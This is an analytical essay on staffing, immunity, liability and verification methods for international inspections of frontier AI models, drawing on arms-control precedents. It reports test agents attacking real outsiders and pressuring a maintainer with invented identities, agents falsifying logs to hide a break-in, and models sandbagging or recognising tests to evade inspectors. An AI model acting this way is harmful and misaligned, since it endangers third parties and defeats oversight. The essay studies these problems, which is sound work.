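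The American centre's much smaller budget, 10 million dollars a year, had stayed the same for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That budget would pay for around 50 people at the highest salary UK AISI pays below its senior leaders, about 195,000 dollars, and leave nothing for computers. A bill in Congress would double the budget, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to 100 million dollars a year.

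If each state paid for its own inspectors, the richest or most eager states would supply most of the team. The IAEA and the OPCW avoid this by collecting contributions from all their members and hiring the inspectors themselves. An AI inspectorate could do the same, but it would still have to compete with AI companies for staff. Some of UK AISI's employees turned down pay packages worth millions to work there. Both British staff and the White House's science director have described such jobs as a "tour of duty".

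People on a tour of duty go back to the industry afterwards, perhaps to a company they have inspected, and many came from it in the first place. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. These careers help explain why the institute became good at its work so quickly, but a host that disliked a finding could use any of them to allege bias.

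A multinational body could require inspectors to sell their shares in AI companies, bar them for a few years from inspecting former employers, and stop them from joining a company soon after inspecting it. Each rule would make recruitment harder, so the body might have to pay inspectors for the period when they could not join a company they had inspected.

### The people a team needs

The tasks and mistakes described so far point to five kinds of specialist:

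| Role | Main work | A problem that shows the need | Who could employ them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test engineers | Prepare agents and virtual computers, and repair faults | o1's trouble with tools | The inspection body |
| Domain experts | Choose tasks, read logs and judge what a score means | o1's lead on Cybench, which came from three cryptography puzzles | The body and the states |
| Statisticians | Decide how many tasks to run and calculate the uncertainty | A lead of four challenges that was too small to be conclusive | The inspection body |
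| Information-security staff | Protect the model and the private tests, and watch the agents | Agents that attacked outsiders in July 2026 | The inspection body, beside the host's own guards |
| Report editors | Check every figure, date and version against the logs | A score of 36% on 13 tasks | The inspection body |

Security staff, unlike editors or statisticians, cannot serve several inspections at once. Agents run day and night, so somebody has to be ready to stop them at any hour. If each employee works about 40 hours a week, keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four employees, or five or six once holidays and illness are included. METR had only six people at Anthropic for all its work there.

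A shared staff could do most of the engineering, statistics and editing, because every party can check the results by rerunning a program or recalculating a percentage. Pooling these jobs would also help states that have few specialists.

Governments will want to use their own people where the work involves national secrets. UK AISI has argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national-security information into their tests. An NSA specialist may know from classified cases whether a model's method would work against a real target, but is unlikely to explain this to inspectors from a dozen countries. Biology raises the same problem, because a good private test may reveal which steps in making a weapon a government considers hardest.

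States could still use this knowledge without asking the others to accept it on trust. For example, Britain might run a secret test with its own staff and tell the inspection body that a model seemed to have a forbidden ability. The shared staff would treat this as a tip and test for the same ability with tasks that every party could examine. If they didn't find it, they would officially report that they had found no breach, even if Britain remained convinced otherwise. This would sometimes let a dangerous model through, but it would also prevent a government from having a rival found in breach on evidence nobody else could see.

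Private companies are another source of tests. Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers, has worked with the American centre on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company keeps the data private. Such a test would help fill the chemistry gap left by the 2024 exercises. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025, so companies from other countries might reasonably ask who had seen the questions.

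### Permanent inspectors and borrowed experts

The IAEA's inspectors are international civil servants, employed by the agency and forbidden to take instructions from any government, including their own. The agency has to propose each inspector to the state concerned, which can refuse the person or withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals obstruct the inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

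In September 2023, Iran used this right to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors at once. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The same tactic could do even more harm to an AI inspectorate, which might have only half a dozen people able to judge the most advanced hacking.

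The OPCW also employs its inspectors, but it sets tighter limits on when states can refuse them. A state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector, and otherwise accepts the person by default. It can object later, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. The organisation normally employs people for no more than seven years. A similar limit would suit AI inspection because skills go out of date quickly, but the inspectorate would lose people who remembered how earlier tests had gone wrong.

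The OPCW bars citizens of the accusing state and the host state from joining a challenge inspection. Copying this rule in an AI agreement would cause staffing problems. If Britain asked for an inspection of an American company, the team could include no British or American inspectors, which would exclude almost everyone who had worked on the 2024 tests. The rule makes sense for preventing bias, but an AI body would have to train enough people from other countries before adopting it. Until then, it could let citizens of the two states advise the team from outside.

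The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying them, so within weeks it had specialists it could not have recruited itself. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

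But some of the governments that lent experts had their own reasons for spying on Iraq. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and had hidden equipment in the commission's monitoring system. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying. Part of the eavesdropping had served the commission's own purpose of learning how Iraq concealed its weapons, but the reports made it hard to defend the inspectors as neutral. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back.

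The Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. UNMOVIC also trained a reserve of outside experts. Its inspectors found no active programmes for banned weapons in the months before the 2003 invasion, although the American and British governments insisted that Iraq had them. The American-led search after the invasion found none either. UNMOVIC's staff resisted pressure from the governments that had most influence over the inspections.

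AI inspectors would be at least as tempting to intelligence agencies, because a copy of a model's weights is the product itself, not just information about it. It would also be hard to establish their independence if they were on loan from a body under close political direction. In October 2026, CNA relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the American testing centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science director and national cyber director. A government is entitled to organise its own testing this way, but other states would struggle to treat those officials as neutral inspectors.

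UNMOVIC's combination of permanent staff and a trained reserve would probably suit AI inspections best. Specialists could take leave from a national institute or a university for an inspection, and the inspection body would pay and direct them until it ended. This would make clear whom the inspectors worked for, although it would not stop a determined spy. The host could also search their equipment for anything unrelated to the test.

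### Inspectors from a state without the technology

A state can inspect weapons that it does not make. In 2007, Britain and Norway began to study how inspectors might confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any, so the inspectors had to work without learning how a warhead was built.

Britain and Norway swapped roles for their first large exercise, in Norway in 2009. Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a weapon, and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the sensitive part of the warhead. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, Norwegians played the inspectors and worked under security more like that of a real weapons site.

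The two countries also jointly developed a measuring device called an information barrier. It detected the radiation from an object in a closed container, compared it with the agreed criteria and showed only a green or a red light. The inspectors got their answer without seeing the measurements, which might have revealed the weapon's design. Because specialists from both countries had worked on the device, each side could look for ways the other might have rigged it.

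Britain "is not home to any major AI developers", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. UK AISI nevertheless became one of the world's most capable testers by examining other countries' models. Norway or Kenya could develop the same skills if companies or a shared testing centre gave them models to practise on.

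An AI version of the British–Norwegian exercises would be fairly cheap. One team could train an open-weight model to hide an ability, and another could try to find it. The teams would then swap roles, so that future inspectors learned how a host might deceive them. UK AISI says it has already run a game of this kind to compare ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. But the British–Norwegian exercises involved two friendly countries and a stand-in for the warhead, so they are better evidence about methods than about how a hostile host would behave.

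### The incident of July 2026

Testing an AI agent can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models 122 times in total on two simulated computer networks, which it was comparing as settings for its hacking tests. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

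In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm, but admitted that in several cases they had come close, and that avoiding harm had depended on people being careful.

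Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs influenced each other because one agent had left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions belonged to a single continuing effort, so these counts don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves about a fifth of the time.

None of the agents broke out of their virtual computers. UK AISI had given them internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. Nobody had instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

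The agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, but UK AISI's security team didn't notice the unusual traffic until the morning of the 28th. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The three-day delay shows why somebody has to watch agents while they work. UK AISI had no monitoring designed for this.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised to add live monitoring that could block an agent's actions, to require a justification for any internet access, and to check that each task could be solved as intended. It also began to audit its earlier tests for similar behaviour. By 23 October, the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported "extensive work" on security and monitoring. *Claude Mythos 5*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, states that UK AISI will run future evaluations without internet access. This is a stronger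 commitment than the tighter controls described in the institute's first report.

Cutting off internet access would have prevented these attacks, but it makes a test less realistic. Inspectors could give an agent copies of the tools and websites it needs on a closed network. If answering a treaty question required a live connection, the team might allow the agent to reach only a short list of addresses.

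Before publishing its account, UK AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, what had happened. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the affected users. UK AISI also planned an independent review by METR. METR knows the field well, but it has supplied tests to UK AISI and works with both companies whose models were involved, so governments in a dispute might prefer a reviewer with fewer ties.

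A multinational team could adopt a few duties from this experience:

- One security officer can stop any test at any time, without the consent of the host or of any national delegation.
- The team preserves the logs and tells the host immediately.
- Within 24 hours, it warns the people affected and the cyber-security agencies of their countries.
- Nobody resumes testing until someone from outside the team has checked the repairs.

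The second and third duties resemble the duty in a 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, to quickly notify other countries of a nuclear accident that may affect them. A fixed deadline matters for AI because a host and the inspectors might both want to keep an embarrassing attack quiet.

### Immunity and compensation

National law is already unclear about who is responsible for such an attack. *For the General Counsel*, by the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal basis for a claim, and also points to American laws against unauthorised access to computers. But liability under those criminal laws generally depends on what a person intended or knew, and nobody at UK AISI seems to have intended the attacks.

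British law has allowed negligence claims against the government since 1947, so a victim in Britain could sue. An American victim who sued at home would face a further obstacle, because foreign governments have broad immunity in American courts. In 2017, a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's suit accusing the Ethiopian government of putting spyware on his computer, holding that the wrong had not taken place entirely within the United States. A claim over an AI agent run by the British government in London could fail for the same reason.

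International inspectors usually have even stronger protection. During an inspection, OPCW inspectors have much the same immunity from arrest and prosecution as diplomats, and the host may not seize their papers or samples. They must respect the host's laws, and the OPCW's director-general can waive their immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the inspections.

AI inspectors would have good reasons to want this protection. The Indian Express describes reporters watching UK AISI staff trick a chatbot into giving instructions for producing anthrax. Such tests are part of the job, but in many countries an ordinary person who collected those instructions could be prosecuted. If inspectors had no immunity, a hostile host government could arrest them for running a test it had agreed to, or seize a laptop to get the private test questions.

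Immunity can also leave innocent victims without a remedy. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation, American courts upheld its immunity, and the UN did not apologise for its role until 2016. If the agreement provided only for immunity, the maintainer of a software project attacked by an AI agent under international inspectors' control could similarly have no remedy.

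Existing inspection agreements do little to help a company or individual in a third country bring a claim. The IAEA's model agreement provides for the state and the agency to settle claims against each other under international law, but it has no procedure for third-country claimants. The Chemical Weapons Convention rules out holding the organisation that implements it liable when its staff breach confidentiality.

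Space law offers a better starting point. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. If an international organisation that has accepted the convention's rules launches the object, the victim's government must first claim from the organisation. If the organisation does not pay the amount due within six months, the government can claim from the organisation's member states that belong to the convention.

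The same rule would suit AI inspections because an outsider cannot know whether an attack came from a badly written prompt, a fault in the model or an open connection. The inspection body would pay first, from a fund financed by all the parties, and then work out who should reimburse it. A developer would owe something if it had concealed that its model behaved dangerously, but not merely because it had switched off filters at the inspectors' request. The host would owe something if it had opened a connection that the team had told it to close.

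Small states might object to sharing the cost of mistakes by engineers from larger states. The parties could set each state's share in proportion to its normal contribution and insure against the largest claims. Harm from a successful attack on widely used software might still exceed any fund they could agree on. That is another reason to spend money on monitoring first.

Immunity should also allow incidents to be investigated. Britain's October 2026 budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If an international team's AI agent attacked a British hospital, the unit would want the team's logs but might have no legal right to obtain them. The agreement could oblige the inspection body to hand over the relevant records while protecting its staff from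 arrest.

National testers also have to answer to elected politicians, at least in principle. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter that its request to meet UK AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee could put pressure on a British institute by making the complaint public, but no national parliament can summon the staff of an international organisation. The parties could require the head of the inspectorate to answer questions in public from a council of all member states every year and after any incident that harmed outsiders.

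## Differences between testing by allies and inspection under a treaty

US AISI and UK AISI tested models from two willing companies on behalf of two allied governments, and no agreement depended on the result. Treaty inspectors might have none of these advantages. Arms control has dealt with some of the resulting difficulties, but others have no proven solution.

### Inspections between rivals

Britain and the United States have shared intercepted communications since the Second World War. US AISI could use a private jailbreak from UK AISI with little risk that either government would use it against the other. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States and China could inspect each other's models.

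Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, answer this doubt by arguing that extreme shared dangers, such as those of the Cuban Missile Crisis, have led rivals to cooperate on arms control before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons, even though this could have helped an attacker choose targets.

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons and let each side check the other's. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, and updated the data every six months. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were for sites with deployed weapons and eight for sites with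 only non-deployed ones.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes how inspectors arrived at a missile base at short notice and chose one missile. They then counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. The host could cover these to hide their design, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that their number still had to be evident. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* states that each one needed its own cover, so the host could not hide several under one.

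Both sides used these rights. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had carried out 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The inspections continued despite the serious dispute over Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation three weeks later. The treaty expired in February 2026.

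New START is good evidence that rivals can inspect each other, but its inspectors had an easier task because they could count warheads without learning how the warheads worked. A rival that sees an AI model's test scores learns how good the host's technology is, which the host may want to hide.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The US government calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry described both plans in similar terms.

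InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House did not say when the US–China channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. None of these three accounts mentions model testing or verification as a subject of the talks.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents rather than comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing those reports. He suggested that existing AI safety institutions could supply the technical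 staff. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed.

Even a modest channel could help future inspectors if the two governments had to write down what they considered a serious incident. But a working channel would not show that they were ready for inspections, because neither would have to give the other access to a model.

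### Voluntary access and legal duties

The 2024 tests were voluntary, and neither government had much reason to obstruct them because no state was under inspection.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show how much outside testing still depends on goodwill. They compared the evidence that AI laws and guidelines seem to require with the access that UK AISI, METR and similar groups routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. In each of their seven main cases, testers had too little access to check every safety claim, though they acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. California considered a bill that would have required third parties to judge the safety of advanced models, but dropped that requirement from the law it eventually passed.

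Baker and colleagues reply that a government could bind the companies on its territory as part of an agreement. The parties could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. They could also presume that the refusal hid something worse, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already applies to private companies through national laws. Under a 1998 American law, the government can seek a search warrant if the owner of a chemical plant turns inspectors away. But the law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and a president could easily make that claim about an advanced AI model. An AI agreement would have to forbid such exceptions or, more realistically, require the host country to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

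A legal duty also raises the question of whom to blame for a violation, because a company might cheat without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government that reported promptly would probably be innocent, while one that stayed silent would come under suspicion.

### Which obligations a model test could check

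The institutes measured what finished models could do, whereas many proposed agreements would limit how developers train models or how much computing power they use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared the measures in eight proposals. Seven included on-site inspectors, six had challenge inspections and three would rerun parts of a developer's declared work to check it. Testing a model's abilities was not among its categories, partly because the comparison covers agreements that rely on controlling hardware. But an earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), also concentrated on unauthorised development and left the question of how to check compliance with testing duties to future work.

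Baker and colleagues do give testing a place. They divide the verification of large-scale AI work into four tasks:

1. Check that the host trained and used its declared models in the way it claims.
2. Check that those models, their data and their code meet the rules.
3. Check that known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
4. Check that there are no hidden data centres.

Model testing belongs to the second task. The other three matter just as much, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of recognising a forbidden model that the host submitted, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A cheating state would use the hidden data centre, so even if better tests raised the 90% to 99%, its risk of being caught would stay at 20%.

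Applied to some possible obligations, many of them among the examples Baker and colleagues give, this division suggests the following:

| Obligation | What a model test could show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test new models for specified dangers | Whether inspectors get the results the host reported | Proof that the host tested every model it should have |
| Release no model above an ability limit | A breach, if the model exceeds the limit | Proof that the released model is the one tested |
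| Keep safeguards on released models | Whether known attacks get past them | Records of the filters and settings in use |
| Disclose all advanced models | Nothing about models the host has hidden | An account of how data centres spent their computing time |
| Keep training below a computing limit | At most a suspicion, if the model is surprisingly able | Measurements from chips and power supplies, and reruns of parts of the training |
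| Exclude certain training data | A hint, if the model knows forbidden material | The data, and proof that the host used no other |
| Stop certain kinds of research | Very little | Interviews, whistleblowers and reviews of code |
| Keep advanced models out of military use | Little, since soldiers and civilians can use the same model | Records of use, and intelligence |

The evidence in the last column is often hard to get. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods for verifying limits on research but warns that some are not ready to use.

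Hidden data centres may be the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific buildings. It had looked only for large sites, and governments with spies and legal powers could do better. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, the search will become harder.

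Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about rules on AI-enabled weapons. States could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project, which suggests that a joint testing centre would be an easier first step than a limit on training.

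Model tests may become necessary even in agreements that start by limiting computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one way around such a limit. A developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller product that stays below the threshold. If the rules apply only to products, an inspector who checks the product's training record will find nothing wrong, although the product may have inherited many of the teacher's abilities. The paper concludes that tests of abilities or outputs must eventually supplement controls based on training compute.

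A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), already combines this kind of testing with inspection. It would ban the largest training runs, monitor medium-sized ones and evaluate the resulting models. The evaluations would help the treaty's technical staff notice if better training methods were producing more capable models from the same amount of computing. This resembles the US and UK institutes' testing in 2024, since the staff would be measuring progress rather than deciding whether a particular host had broken a rule.

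### Models used only inside a company

The institutes' pre-deployment evaluations were tied to a public release. A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Baker and colleagues warn that checks on public products would miss private uses such as disinformation campaigns, cyber-attacks and unsafe research.

Models can also do harm before companies release them. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An inspection timed to a product's release could have come too late to prevent the attack.

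Baker and colleagues' solution is to test models at set points during development, such as whenever training compute or a standard test score has risen by an agreed amount. If the parties tested at every doubling of training compute, a model whose compute grew 64-fold would be tested six times. Most of these tests would have to be automated, since a team of experts could hardly start again each time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could prove a developer had run the tests on schedule and on the right model.

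This would cover the models that a host declared. To find undeclared ones, inspectors would have to account for the host's computing power. Most of the methods that Baker and colleagues examine work only for activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months, and running a finished model for a small group of users takes far less computing power. Only two of their six groups of methods might detect use on that scale: security features inside the chips, and devices that record traffic between chips.

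Intelligence agencies would also resist inspection of a model they were still using. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could allow a delay between the use of a model and its verification. The delay might make an agreement acceptable, but inspectors would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have recently found that models from several companies can sometimes distinguish a test from real use and behave differently. Seth and Sankarapu explain that this weakens any reassuring result, because a model that hides an aim or ability during a test leaves the same record as one that never had it. More tests of the same kind cannot tell the two apart.

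Hidden capabilities would be a bigger problem under a treaty. In 2024, the companies had little reason to understate their models' capabilities, but a state bound by a limit would have a strong one. It could train a model to do badly whenever a prompt resembled an inspector's. Baker and colleagues add that a host might recognise inspectors by their internet addresses and send their questions to a different model.

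Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, so a test could still prove a breach. Inspectors would have to get evidence of compliance from other sources.

Testers can examine a model's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that learns which patterns accompany, for instance, a deceptive answer. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

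Deception may be rare, in which case most of the probe's flags would be wrong even if it flagged only about 1% of honest answers. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of the deceptive answers will find nine or ten, but it will also flag about 100 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten will be correct. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look more closely, but they could hardly accuse a state on that basis.

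Probes require access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside testers seldom get. Seth and Sankarapu want voluntary testing agreements to include this access, but they do not think these methods are mature enough to close the gap on their own.

Staff could also provide evidence, because if a state trains its model to fail inspections, some of its engineers must know. Baker and colleagues think states could introduce interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers sooner than any other method. Success would depend on how many people knew and how loyal they were, so these methods would work better against a large company than against a small military unit.

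### Secret tests between rivals

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Inspectors would have to keep such a test from the host even if there were no risk of the host training its model on the questions.

Test questions can leak even when nobody means to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Rivals would have more reason than allies to exploit a leak. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep parts of their tests secret from both developers and other states. If a treaty relied on states to pool their best tests, they would probably withhold those and share weaker ones.

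One proposed remedy is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. It would work in four steps:

1. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the hardware.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The host and the inspectors each check that it matches the software they agreed on.
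3. The host sends in its model and the inspectors send in their tests, both encrypted.
4. Once both sides have approved the program, the enclave runs the tests and releases only the agreed result.

The result can contain so little information that it reveals almost nothing else. A pass or fail is one bit, while the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 1.6 trillion bits.

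UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried using privacy-enhancing technologies for external scrutiny of an AI model in 2024, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). They used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so there was nothing secret to protect. The test itself took less than two hours.

In the trial that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026, both sides had real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it keeps private. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI tests, supplied questions that no model had processed. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private questions on the same model.

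The trial was an advance on 2024, but rival states could not accept the arrangement as it stood. Outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code, and AVERI had to agree to proceed without a full inspection. Google's own services signed and checked the proof that the enclave was running the right software. The trial also used only one advanced chip, while the largest models need many working together.

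The deeper problem is that the parties have to trust the companies supplying the technology. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to defeat it. That is reassuring for two businesses, but China would have little reason to rely on it if both companies were American and subject to the same government, and the United States would have the same doubt about Chinese suppliers. Harack adds that the designers of this technology did not build it to withstand attacks by great powers.

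Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build, guard and inspect together. While a host runs its model at home, trusted equipment records a fingerprint of the model and its data. The host later brings the originals to the neutral centre, where a program checks them against the fingerprint. Inspectors also run their secret tests there, and only the results leave the centre.

Nobody has yet shown that such a centre could keep secrets from the states that built it. Harack and colleagues list a plan for one among the research still to be done, though they think a few years of serious effort could produce a working system. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that states could often make up for immature technology by allowing more physical access, such as inspections of data centres. This would be quicker to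 arrange but would expose more of the host's secrets to human inspectors.

Tight security also makes tests less informative. If only a pass or fail result leaves the secure environment, inspectors cannot read the logs to find out whether an agent cheated, refused or struggled with a faulty tool. Baker and colleagues suggest letting people or AI agents run follow-up tests inside the secure environment, but acknowledge that it would be harder to stop people than AI agents from carrying secrets out.

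A neutral body could also hold the tests. Each state would add tasks to a sealed reserve, and the body would draw some at random for each inspection and then retire them. MLCommons already keeps a reserve of unused questions and binds the suppliers who write them to secrecy. A reserve of 1,000 short questions would last 20 inspections at 50 questions each. Hacking tasks are much harder to produce, and one thorough inspection could have used up all the private ones UK AISI had in 2024.

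The parties would also have to trust tasks they had never seen. A state might contribute tasks that its own models perform unusually poorly on, which would make those models look safer than they are. Harack and colleagues recommend developing ways to show that a private test measures what its owner claims, but admit that these may never be perfect. The body's staff could check each task before accepting it, and the body could report whether leaving out any one state's tasks would change the result.

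### Which parts of the 2024 procedure would transfer

Most of the technical methods would suit a treaty with some changes. The main arrangements that would not transfer are those that depended on goodwill.

| Part of the 2024 procedure | Would it transfer? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source test software | As it stands | Every party can read it and rerun the tests |
| Repairing faults on practice tasks before the official run | As it stands | It protects the host and the inspectors from misleading scores |
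| Publishing the uncertainty of each score | As it stands | Any party can check the calculation |
| Reference models | With changes | Keep one old model as a permanent control |
| Separate tests by each team | With changes | Have each team repeat a random sample of the other's tests |
| Private test sets | With changes | Run them where neither the host nor a rival state can copy them |
| Access to a version that does not refuse | With changes | Make it a duty, and check that the version has all the abilities of the original |
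| Testing before public release | With changes | Begin before the company uses the model internally |
| Showing early findings to the developer | With changes | Set a deadline and publish the host's reply |
| Public reports | With changes | Answer the treaty's question, and list what is missing |
| Access by invitation | Not at all | Inspectors need a legal right that the host cannot withdraw at will |
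| Taking the developer's word for which model it supplied | Not at all | The host may have a reason to substitute another |
| A grader built by the developer | Not at all | The host could make it lenient |
| Declining to judge the result | Not at all | The parties need a finding on whether the host kept the agreement |
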